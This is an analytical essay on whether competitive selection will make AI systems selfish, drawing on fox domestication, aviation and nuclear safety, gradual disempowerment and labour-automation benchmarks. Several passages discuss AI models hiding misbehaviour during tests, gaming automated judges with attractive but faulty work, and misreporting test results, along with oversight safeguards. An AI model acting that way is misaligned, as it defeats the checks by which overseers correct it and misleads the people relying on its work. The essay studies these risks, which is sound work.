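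Within six generations, some of the foxes licked the experimenters' hands, wagged their tails when people approached and whined when they left. By the fifteenth generation, the tame foxes' stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a later study that compared 12 to 19 foxes, from a line bred for tameness for over 30 generations, with nine or ten ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The tame foxes were more willing to take food from a person's hand, and they had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood before and after handlers caught them. Hybrids of the two lines fell in between, as we would expect if the difference is partly genetic.

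Breeding only from the tamest 10% of foxes is very intense selection. If tameness follows a bell curve, those foxes are on average about 1.75 standard deviations tamer than the population. The breeder's equation multiplies this difference by the trait's heritability to predict the change in the next generation. With a heritability of 0.25, for example, average tameness would rise by about 0.44 standard deviations per generation, and after six generations the average fox would be tamer than 99% of the founders. This selection, in a population that meets all of Lewontin's conditions, produced animals that seek out human company.

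The researchers also bred a second line of foxes for aggression, and those foxes became aggressive. The species was the same and selection was again strong, but the breeders had reversed the criterion. This is direct evidence that the strength of selection does not determine which traits it favors.

The speed of the change is less impressive given the founding foxes' history. *Human Social Evolution* notes that people had already bred the founding population in captivity for about 50 years. According to *Being a Dog*, the foxes came from a Canadian farmed population that breeders had selected for docility over more than 50 generations. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* infers from the rapid change in the first ten generations that selection acted on genetic variation the founders already had. The experiment therefore shows how quickly breeders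 can concentrate existing tameness, but not how long it would take to create it. This limit matters less for AI, because developers can train new variants to be docile instead of waiting for docile ones to appear.

The breeders selected only for tameness, but their foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails, mottled coats, shorter snouts and longer breeding seasons. These side effects were harmless, and Belyaev had predicted them. An AI developer who selects for helpfulness will also change other traits, and may not be able to predict which.

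Belyaev also had no competitors, which was another advantage over an AI developer. If another institute had bred foxes faster by skipping the tameness test, his institute in Novosibirsk would have lost nothing.

### Which "natural selection"?

The foxes are a counterexample to the claim that natural selection in the minimal sense tends to produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks conflates definitions by using the minimal sense to show that AI undergoes natural selection, then relying on the behaviour of lions and cuckoos, which evolved by blind selection, to predict what AI will become. They don't object to calling breeding a form of natural selection, as long as the term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.

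Hendrycks had anticipated part of this charge. In the appendix to his paper he explains why he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection, and he gives several reasons:

- Godfrey-Smith has written that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself".
- Artificial selection is unreliable even without competition, because AI systems can pass a test without having the trait that it is meant to measure.
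- A developer who removes selfish traits may make a less competitive product, and other developers can still build the selfish version.
- Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it. Hendrycks compares the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign to be secure.
- The people in charge mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices express competition more than their own wishes.

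The quotation from Godfrey-Smith doesn't help him, because Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves. They say it is crucial to which traits evolve, and the example of the foxes supports this.

The argument about less competitive products is better, but it assumes that selfish agents win customers, which depends on whom the selfishness harms. A business might well prefer an agent that deceives the tax authorities on its behalf, but not one that deceives the business itself, at least if it could tell. Competition between owners therefore favours AI that harms outsiders for its owner's benefit, much as people have bred fighting dogs that attack other animals but not their handlers. Such AI could be very bad for outsiders, but it is different from AI that protects itself against everyone, and Hendrycks needs a further argument to show that the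 first leads to the second. He could argue, for example, that an agent skilled at deceiving outsiders will eventually deceive its owner.

His last reason is the strongest, because a developer whose competitors dictate every choice can foresee the danger and still be unable to avoid it. Testing this reason requires evidence about how freely developers choose.

### Traits that hide from the breeder

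A capable AI system might work out what its developers want to see, unlike the foxes, which did not know they were being graded. Hendrycks expects this to limit any selection against selfishness. He points out that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who explains that people with predatory tendencies usually hold back when others might punish them, and so pass the tendencies on. Hendrycks also gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests but not in normal driving.

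Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. They agree that a selfish AI which understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they reply that an AI would hide such a goal only if it already had it, so the objection may assume the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that for selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection, there would have to be many generations of AI, each slightly more selfish than the last, and designers would have to fail to select effectively against the trait at every stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

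The charge of circularity is fair if the objection is meant to explain how selfishness begins. But Hendrycks explicitly assumes an agent already has some selfish traits and asks whether people could remove them. That argument isn't circular, but he still has to explain where the first selfish traits come from.

Training could supply one. Suppose developers train an agent to increase sales, and it comes to treat higher sales as a lasting goal. If it also understands that testers retrain agents that mislead customers, it can protect that goal by behaving well during tests. It would need no prior desire to survive. This would avoid the circularity, but only by relying on instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich set aside. The selfishness would come from how a single system reasons, and selection by people would merely fail to remove it.

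Boudry doubts that AI systems have goals of this kind. He distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every context and belong to a coherent self, from a program's narrow targets, which depend on the task. In biology, he adds, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading wing markings does not know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread when the markings work. He argues that deception does not benefit a deployed language model in this way, because the model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

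This last claim seems too strong. Customers keep the products that satisfy them, and developers build on the models that score well. A model that hides its mistakes may therefore have more descendants than one that admits them, whether or not it has goals in Boudry's fuller sense.

Concealment could build up even without any goals. Suppose that in each generation 10% of models start to misbehave openly. Developers retrain them, which cures eight in ten but teaches the other two only to behave well during tests. If later versions inherit the hidden habit, about 18% of models will have it after ten generations. If developers can find and cure half of the hidden cases in each generation, perhaps by inspecting the models' internals, the share levels off at about 4%. If they can find and cure only a tenth, it levels off at about 17%.

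The numbers in this example are invented, but it supplies the gradual build-up that Boudry and Friederich ask for, and it does so without assuming any selfishness. Most of the build-up belongs to the transmission term, since retraining creates the hidden habit. Where the habit also wins customers, selection would add to the build-up, as in Harris's model. The example also suggests measuring how much hidden misbehaviour developers find by methods other than watching what a model does in tests.

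### Boudry's restatement

In a May 2026 essay for Quillette, published after Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper on evolvable AI, Boudry repeated that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Boudry's Substack version also quotes and answers several objections from Müller and colleagues.

Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls AI reproduction centrally. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, customers and competitors can all modify and copy it, which they think looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that breeding done by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of separate and often unconscious decisions. He also suggests that because people's tastes vary, one type of AI, such as a selfish one, is less likely to emerge everywhere.

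This is a good reply unless some trait helps products sell to nearly every kind of buyer. One candidate is the ability to make work look better than it is. Buyers of legal, medical and accounting software want different things, but they all have to judge work they can't fully check. Such a trait could spread as easily in a varied market as in a uniform one.

The second objection is that later selection can undo a careful company's work. A company may select for docility, but online platforms may then select for engagement or evading filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability. Boudry answers that in these cases people are still breeding AI for human purposes, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that this isn't blind selection. But his example also shows that a domesticated product can harm millions of its users while its makers prosper,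 so human control over selection is little reassurance about safety.

Müller and colleagues also think AI differs from farm animals in what people select for. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument that breeders have selected animals for traits that leave human control intact, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. On their account, this matters because people control other species largely by being cleverer. But Boudry points to chess computers, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

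Chess computers show that ability in a task need not bring a desire to escape, but they are weak evidence about general-purpose agents because a chess program can only choose moves. Control can also weaken without any desire to escape, if people can no longer tell whether an AI's work is sound. In its summary, the institute goes too far in the other direction by claiming that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people. An increase in ability is plausible, but whether deception becomes more likely depends on what developers reward.

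Boudry's most optimistic evidence is that when laboratories find deception, they retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases, so he thinks deception lowers fitness. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has driven companies to build better alignment tools and that models now do better on alignment tests. The plain-language version of Boudry and Friederich's paper also mentions customers who complain that cautious chatbots have become boring.

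This shows that competition does not always push companies towards recklessness. Test scores are harder to interpret, because they would rise whether models became more honest or only better at passing tests. Complaints about caution also suggest that some customers would reward a company for being less cautious.

### Why AI became less transparent

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already made it less safe. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching about 200 million moves a second. Programs of this kind followed explicit rules that people could read, had separate parts for separate jobs, and could come with mathematical guarantees of correctness.

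In the 2010s, researchers turned to deep learning, in which a large network learns from data or experience. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess, and within hours of playing against itself it could beat typical human players. It mastered Go by the same method, a game Deep Blue could never have played. But nobody could read AlphaZero's reasons for a move as they could read Deep Blue's rules. Language models then picked up skills that their makers had not planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, which its makers had tried to prevent. Hendrycks notes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AI and now talk about "steering" it.

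He concludes that people gave up control voluntarily because they were competing to build the most impressive models. Developers did lose transparency, and they evidently valued performance more. But the history doesn't show that competition overrode their wishes. A researcher with no rivals might also have chosen deep learning, because rule-based programs could not write a convincing speech, however many resources went into them. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need cases where a transparent method worked almost as well and developers still abandoned it for fear of falling behind rivals.

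Transparency also does not guarantee safety. Deep Blue was safe mainly because it could only play chess. A rule-based system controlling missiles could be very dangerous even if its rules were perfectly readable.

### Aircraft and reactors

Other dangerous technologies became safer while companies competed to sell them. Hendrycks himself reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over about 20 years. Boudry and Friederich attribute the improvement in aviation to better engineering, regulation, and customers who put safety first. An airline that neglects safety can lose its reputation and then its business. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, evidence of poor security led to expensive settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

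Nuclear power followed a similar course, with reactors becoming safer over the decades even though early critics predicted that competing operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly. Boudry and Friederich count nuclear power among the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even including its accidents. The same critics feared that civilian reactors would spread nuclear weapons. This happened in some early cases, but governments have also offered help with civilian reactors in exchange for promises not to build weapons.

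These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety. But governments regulated both industries closely, so the examples don't show that competition produces safety. The American aviation regulator must approve a new aircraft design before it enters service, so an airline can't gain an advantage by flying an unapproved plane. Much of the world's nuclear power comes from state-owned companies or regulated monopolies, which face less competition than AI laboratories do.

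Nuclear power is also an awkward example for optimists because its safety rules may have reduced its fitness in competition with coal and gas. Boudry and Friederich report that some analysts consider the rules excessive and blame them for holding the industry back. Society accepted that disadvantage, but an AI laboratory that accepted a similar one could lose its customers to a laboratory in a country with looser rules.

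The table gives rough judgements about how AI differs from the other two technologies.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a failure | Mostly passengers and crew | Workers and people nearby | Users, or strangers anywhere |
| How a failure comes to light | A crash that investigators can trace | Radiation that instruments can measure | Often slowly, and hard to trace to one model |
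| Who approves a new design | A regulator | A regulator | Mostly the developer |
| Ways it can fail | Well studied | A fairly short list | Open-ended |

Boudry and Friederich discuss two of the differences themselves. The first is AI's wide range of uses. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, and work out the causes of each. Officials trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch for a few critical steps, such as uranium enrichment. But AI could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a biological weapon, by concentrating political power, or in some way nobody has thought of. Boudry and Friederich accept that this makes regulation harder, but they don't think it favours selfishness. They expect an AI with many uses to go through many tests, each with its own human selector.

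This reply is mostly right. An AI system can be hard to make safe without being selfish, and Hendrycks needs to show that it would be selfish. But the reply assumes that the tests catch different faults, and tests that all rely on a model's visible behaviour can miss the same ones.

The second difference is opacity, meaning that engineers can't fully explain what a deep learning system does. Boudry and Friederich again cite breeders, whose selection was not blind even though they knew no genetics. They concede that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again and made new varieties of potato poisonous.

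The potatoes show the weakness of the comparison. A breeder could see the size of a potato but not the poison in it, so selecting for visible traits gave no protection until somebody fell ill. The damage stayed small because a new variety spread slowly and farmers could stop planting it, whereas a developer can give the same model to millions of people on the same day. Developers can still select for the traits they can see in an opaque model, but some traits stay hidden, and fast copying increases the harm from missing one.

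### Choices that nobody wants to make

Competition between states is harder to regulate than competition between airlines. Boudry argues, in the plain-language version of the paper, that even hostile governments would want AI that obeys them, including any killer robots they build, because a selfish system might turn on its makers.

He is surely right about what governments want, but they may still risk getting something else. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that giving AI more control over weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, and that refusing would mean certain defeat if the enemy went ahead. They might reasonably take the risk unless they think losing control would be more than ten times as bad as defeat.

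If both sides reason this way and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 19%. If the sides are evenly matched, each has the same chance of winning whether both hand over control or neither does, so they run that risk of disaster for no advantage. Both would prefer an agreement, but neither can safely hold back alone. Competition overrides the selectors in a case like this, however much foresight they have.

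AI companies are not at war, and how closely their situation resembles this one depends on how much a company loses by holding back. Three events in 2026 give some evidence.

In April, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave them access to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

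Anthropic was therefore free to decide who used its best model and when, which counts against the view that competition dictates every choice. But it had a lead, and it delayed general release of that class of model by only about two months. A company seven months ahead can wait that long and still be first. If its rivals had been only a few weeks behind, the same delay would have hurt it much more, and we can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic would have accepted that.

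On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This supports Boudry and Friederich's picture of selectors who look ahead and want to stay in charge. It also supports Hendrycks, because a company that felt free to hold back alone would need an agreement less. OpenAI gives up little until other laboratories accept the proposal, so the proposal is stronger evidence of its leaders' fears than of their willingness to make sacrifices.

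An agreement would also need a measure that everyone trusts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he had objections to the measure. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If so, they would compete just as hard in areas the limit didn't cover.

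Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, but it requires very little of them. The companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories gave up almost no freedom, so the agreement can't show whether they would accept serious restrictions. The absences matter more, because if a later version did impose such restrictions, a signatory could lose ground to Google or Meta, which is the situation Hendrycks describes.

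These events suggest that a leading developer has some freedom to delay a model or restrict who uses it. There is much less evidence that one could give up an important advantage for years while its rivals did not.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is fixed, and he proposes safeguards at several levels. The first is to choose an AI's goals carefully, because they can easily backfire. He tells the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. More rescues followed, until people realised that the dog was pushing children into the river. To keep an AI from pursuing one goal too far, he suggests a simulated "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right. If they gave utilitarianism a 40% chance, it would get 40% of the delegates. The delegates would bargain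 and vote on what the AI should do.

The second level is inside the AI. One proposal is an artificial conscience, a separate module that assesses each action the AI is considering and blocks the harmful ones. Researchers could also inspect a network's internal workings for signs of deception, or train other networks to do so. Hendrycks is less confident in requiring AI to report its beliefs honestly, because an AI could honestly believe that a dangerous plan was safe.

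He admits that every safeguard has flaws and hopes that several together will catch what each one misses. How well this works depends on whether they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss a tenth of dangerous systems and do fail independently, only one dangerous system in a thousand will get past all three. If the same trick defeats all three, one in ten will.

The remaining proposals concern institutions. Hendrycks would like AI systems with different goals to band together, with human help, and restrain any system that tries to seize power. He calls this a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, or if the systems conspired against people. He also wants governments to regulate AI as they do aircraft, but without waiting for disasters first. He would withhold legal rights from AI for several decades, since rights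 could prevent people from removing dangerous systems. Above all, he calls for unprecedented cooperation between companies and between countries.

The technical proposals depend on the institutional ones. If an artificial conscience makes an agent slower or less profitable, careless companies can leave it out, so it will spread only if customers want it or the law requires it.

Most of these remedies amount to domestication. Hendrycks wants people to decide which AI systems survive and to "cull" the unsafe ones, and he says a Leviathan could help domesticate other AIs. Boudry and Friederich also insist that people must always control which systems reproduce. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want that control to be centralised, "absolute and complete". The two sides agree more about what to do than about whether developers already have the control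 they need.

Hendrycks may be asking for more than necessary when he urges companies and countries to "extinguish competitive pressures". Airlines still compete on price, routes and service, but none can undercut the others by flying planes that the regulator hasn't approved. An AI regulator with similar powers could leave competition in place and change which products can win. The regulator would need tests that a model couldn't pass by hiding its faults, and support from enough countries that developers couldn't escape the rules by moving.

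## Whether development selects for replacing people

Where no regulator decides which AI products can win, customers do much of the selecting, and many of them are buying work they would otherwise pay a person to do. Hendrycks treats the spread of automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over humans. To test this, we need to compare AI systems that compete for the same work. If Hendrycks is right, those that do more of the job without a person should gain more use, money and successors.

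That claim can be false even while AI takes over whole occupations. Suppose ten companies sell equally autonomous bookkeeping agents that together replace every bookkeeper in a country. No agent has spread by being more autonomous than its rivals, so there has been no selection for autonomy. The claim could also be true while employment grows, if more autonomous agents drive out less autonomous ones but cheaper bookkeeping attracts so many new clients that firms hire more bookkeepers.

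### Automation as a sign of selection

Hendrycks compares AIs and people as if they were rivals in a single population. Computer chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine that thought at that speed could do 11 days of human thinking in a second. Software can also copy itself perfectly, while a new person takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years to raise and educate. He cites the American legend of John Henry, a railway worker who beat a steam drill but died of the effort, and expects that people will eventually be unable to compete in mental work either. In his lecture slides, he adds that competition rewards companies for reducing human control, partly because people are costly and unreliable.

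Treating people and AI as competing variants makes sense if the population consists of ways of doing a task. A clerk and a program are then two variants, and the program is fitter if more employers adopt it. But a clerk who loses a job to software does not leave fewer descendants, and the software does not become more selfish by replacing the clerk. Automatic lifts replaced lift operators almost completely, but people don't treat this as evidence about how lifts will evolve. Automation is good evidence that AI beats people at some task, but much weaker evidence about which AI systems beat other AI systems, which is the competition through which AI traits could accumulate.

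### From a buyer's saving to the next model

For selection to favour replacement, several things must happen in turn:

1. A buyer saves money by choosing the more autonomous system.
2. The saving brings the system's developer more revenue.
3. The revenue pays for more computing power.
4. The developer uses that power to train a successor that is at least as autonomous.

The first step depends heavily on how long it takes to check the AI's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark whose tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Expert graders took over an hour to compare the finished pieces of work. Suppose the AI costs almost nothing to run, and a professional spends one hour checking its work and redoes the whole task if the work is unacceptable. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the human time per task averages 1 + 7(1 − p) hours.

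| Chance that the AI's work is acceptable | Human hours per task | Share of those hours spent on checking |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.95 | 14% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 22% |
| 90% | 1.7 | 59% |
| 99% | 1.07 | 93% |

The AI saves time once it succeeds at more than one task in seven. As it improves, checking its work becomes most of the remaining cost, so the next large saving comes from removing the check. This supports Hendrycks's prediction that oversight will weaken, even without reckless managers. In this example, checking is still worthwhile if an unnoticed failure costs more than 7 + 1/(1 − p) hours of a professional's pay, where p is the AI's success rate. That is nine hours' pay at a success rate of 50% and 107 hours' at 99%. A sensible firm might therefore stop checking slide decks long before it stopped checking bridge designs.

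Headline figures usually leave out the time people spend checking a model's work. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that models did GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, counting only computing time and the price of using the model. If checking took an hour, even a free and instant model that never failed would cut the human time only by a factor of seven. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the OpenAI model as an AI engineer available for under $6 an hour, but comparing that price with an engineer's salary also leaves out the time spent checking.

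An AI product could save its users a great deal without earning its developer much. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that customers are very sensitive to price and increasingly see AI services as interchangeable. They expect competition to hold prices down and leave much of the benefit with customers.

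The same data suggest that selection between products can be fast. Only 20% to 45% of customers stay with a major AI provider for a year, and switching rises when companies release important new models. But some of those who leave may stop paying for AI altogether. These are also private customers, nearly all on plans that cost $30 a month or less. A company that has built its accounts department around one agent may be much slower to switch.

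Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, attribute the boom in data centres to both current and expected future demand. Investors can therefore pay for the computing power for a more autonomous successor before anyone has bought the current version. This makes the third step faster, but it also makes that step depend on forecasts, which play no part in blind selection.

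The last step is the laboratory's choice, since it can spend the profits from a coding agent on a video generator. But laboratories also use their own agents to do research, so an agent that does more of this work alone can help build its successor regardless of what it earns outside the company. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of effort by coding agents for every human workday.

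### When institutions no longer need people

The consequences could go well beyond lost jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system sought power and every system did what its owner asked.

The argument begins with why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People vote and choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most consumers can spend because they work. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers need.

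Governments would also depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, but an automated security force might not refuse. The state could share out the profits from AI, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

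Several pressures favour replacing people with AI. Companies can copy AI labour quickly, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes AI more likely to take those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that resist these pressures to lose out to those that don't.

This is also a selection argument, but it concerns companies and states, which are only marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. In one respect it is stronger than Hendrycks's argument, because obedient AI is enough to produce the result. Domestication, which Boudry and Friederich offer as the main safeguard, would not prevent it, because the owners could keep complete control of their AI systems while everyone else lost influence.

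The comparison with oil states is less convincing. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a government's independence from ordinary taxpayers. The argument is also of little use as an early warning. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so healthy wages today are compatible with both success and disaster.

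*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection has some merit, because mass unemployment could lead voters to demand limits on AI, or leave too few customers to pay for the next generation of models. But the interruption would have to come while people still had the power to cause it.

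### What the tests reward

If developers choose between prototypes partly by test scores, the tests act as selection criteria. Two prominent tests compare AI directly with paid professionals.

For GDPval, OpenAI selected from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, choosing the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as designs, spreadsheets and slide decks. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. They may sometimes have guessed, because the models had recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

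Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), with Hendrycks as a senior author, set a harder test in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought past projects from freelancers, including animations, floor plans and product designs, and gave AI agents the original briefs and files. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

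In a third approach, the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and scored them against the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tested | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which experts graded 220 | 240 freelance projects | Research, coding, design and other regular work |
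| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours | Varies |
| Measure | AI's work is as good as a professional's, or better | A client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's | Share of the required standards met |
| Best score | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

Later models have improved on the GDPval score, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has also risen quickly. It was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 came from only 218 of the projects because, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of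 freelance jobs*, the American government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish.

Better models account for only part of the increase. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 a project, while Fable 5 had $150, along with professional software and a second agent that criticised its work. If Fable 5 used the full $150 each time, it would spend about $950 for each acceptable project, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The true cost may be lower, since Fable 5 may not have always reached the limit. Even so, buyers may not save money when the automation rate is high.

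The tests reward finished work delivered without further help. GDPval gives all the instructions at the start, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to a client. A model that excelled at helping a professional think through a difficult problem would get no credit for it. OpenAI says in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that it built GDPval to track how well models can help people. But a test that compares two finished documents can't distinguish helping the professional from replacing them. If developers choose models by such scores, they will select for replacing people whether or not they intend to.

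They may also select for the appearance of good work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. A developer who used such a judge to choose between prototypes would reward this trick.

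High scores also don't amount to full automation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect better scores to go with greater usefulness but consider the tasks too self-contained to represent whole jobs. On Epoch's tasks, meeting 65% of the standards still counted as failure, because a colleague would have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, then reported the resulting failures as a discovery about those models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these newer models did not meet Epoch's standard for employees either.

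Epoch has partly automated one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so the researchers removed the task from the test. This suggests that the rewards for autonomy may rise in steps. A model that does 60% of a job properly and one that does 65% both still need a person's help, so buyers may hardly care about the difference. A model that can finish the job reliably can take over the whole job. If selection for replacement is weak today, that is therefore poor evidence that it will stay weak.

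### Who uses AI, and for what

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) comes closest to testing whether better performance on professional work leads to more use. It covers business customers' requests to the company's most capable reasoning models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April 20 and November 22, requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. These models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold.

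The researchers also compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales. Use tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34. Differences in improvement would account for only about 12% of the differences in growth, and with 19 departments, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for the replacement claim. A rise in requests could also mean people are getting more help instead of handing over whole tasks.

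Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its Claude models, tries to separate the two. It counts a conversation as automation if the user delegates a task with little discussion, or only passes back errors until the task is done, and as augmentation if the user develops the work together with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. In the September 2025 edition, automation made up about half of conversations in the Claude app, but 77% of businesses' use through their own software. This gap is partly to be expected, since companies often connect Claude to their software so that nobody has to type the requests. The figures are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this industry.

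AI that assists one worker can automate the work of another. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed over 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Among messages about tasks that belong to a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's. A salesperson may use ChatGPT as an assistant to explore customer data, but the company may then no longer need an analyst for that work. The share of conversations classed as automation can therefore understate how much work AI takes from people.

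### Jobs in 2026

So far, AI seems to have had little effect on overall employment. In an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues describe its effects on the American labour market as small and somewhat mixed. They also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which may be part of the reason. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

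The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with about half the gain coming from higher output (up 0.8%) and half from lower employment (down 0.7%). Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Both forecasts date from early 2026 or before, so neither reflects the much more capable agents that companies released later that year.

None of this directly tests the claim about selection, because employment figures reflect the combined effect of all AI products and don't show whether the more autonomous ones are being adopted faster than the others.

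### Rival explanations

AI may be becoming more autonomous simply because developers are making it so. OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" and, Linford reports, said in September 2026 that it had done so. A rise in autonomy from such plans belongs to the transmission term. Whether design or selection is responsible matters for policy, though not to a worker who loses a job. If the cause is design, a government could influence the trend by persuading or regulating a handful of developers, without having to change what millions of customers want.

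Developers may aim at automation because they expect customers to pay for it, and Hendrycks could fairly count this as support for his view that competition drives development. But developers can misjudge the market, and they would find that out only after release.

Buyers may prefer assistance to replacement, depending largely on who is paying. An employer may want to save a salary, but an accountant who buys a $20 subscription wants help with accounts, not a system that replaces accountants. A professional who is legally responsible for the result may also want to approve each stage. Products sold to workers and products sold to their employers could therefore come under opposite pressures, even if both run on the same model.

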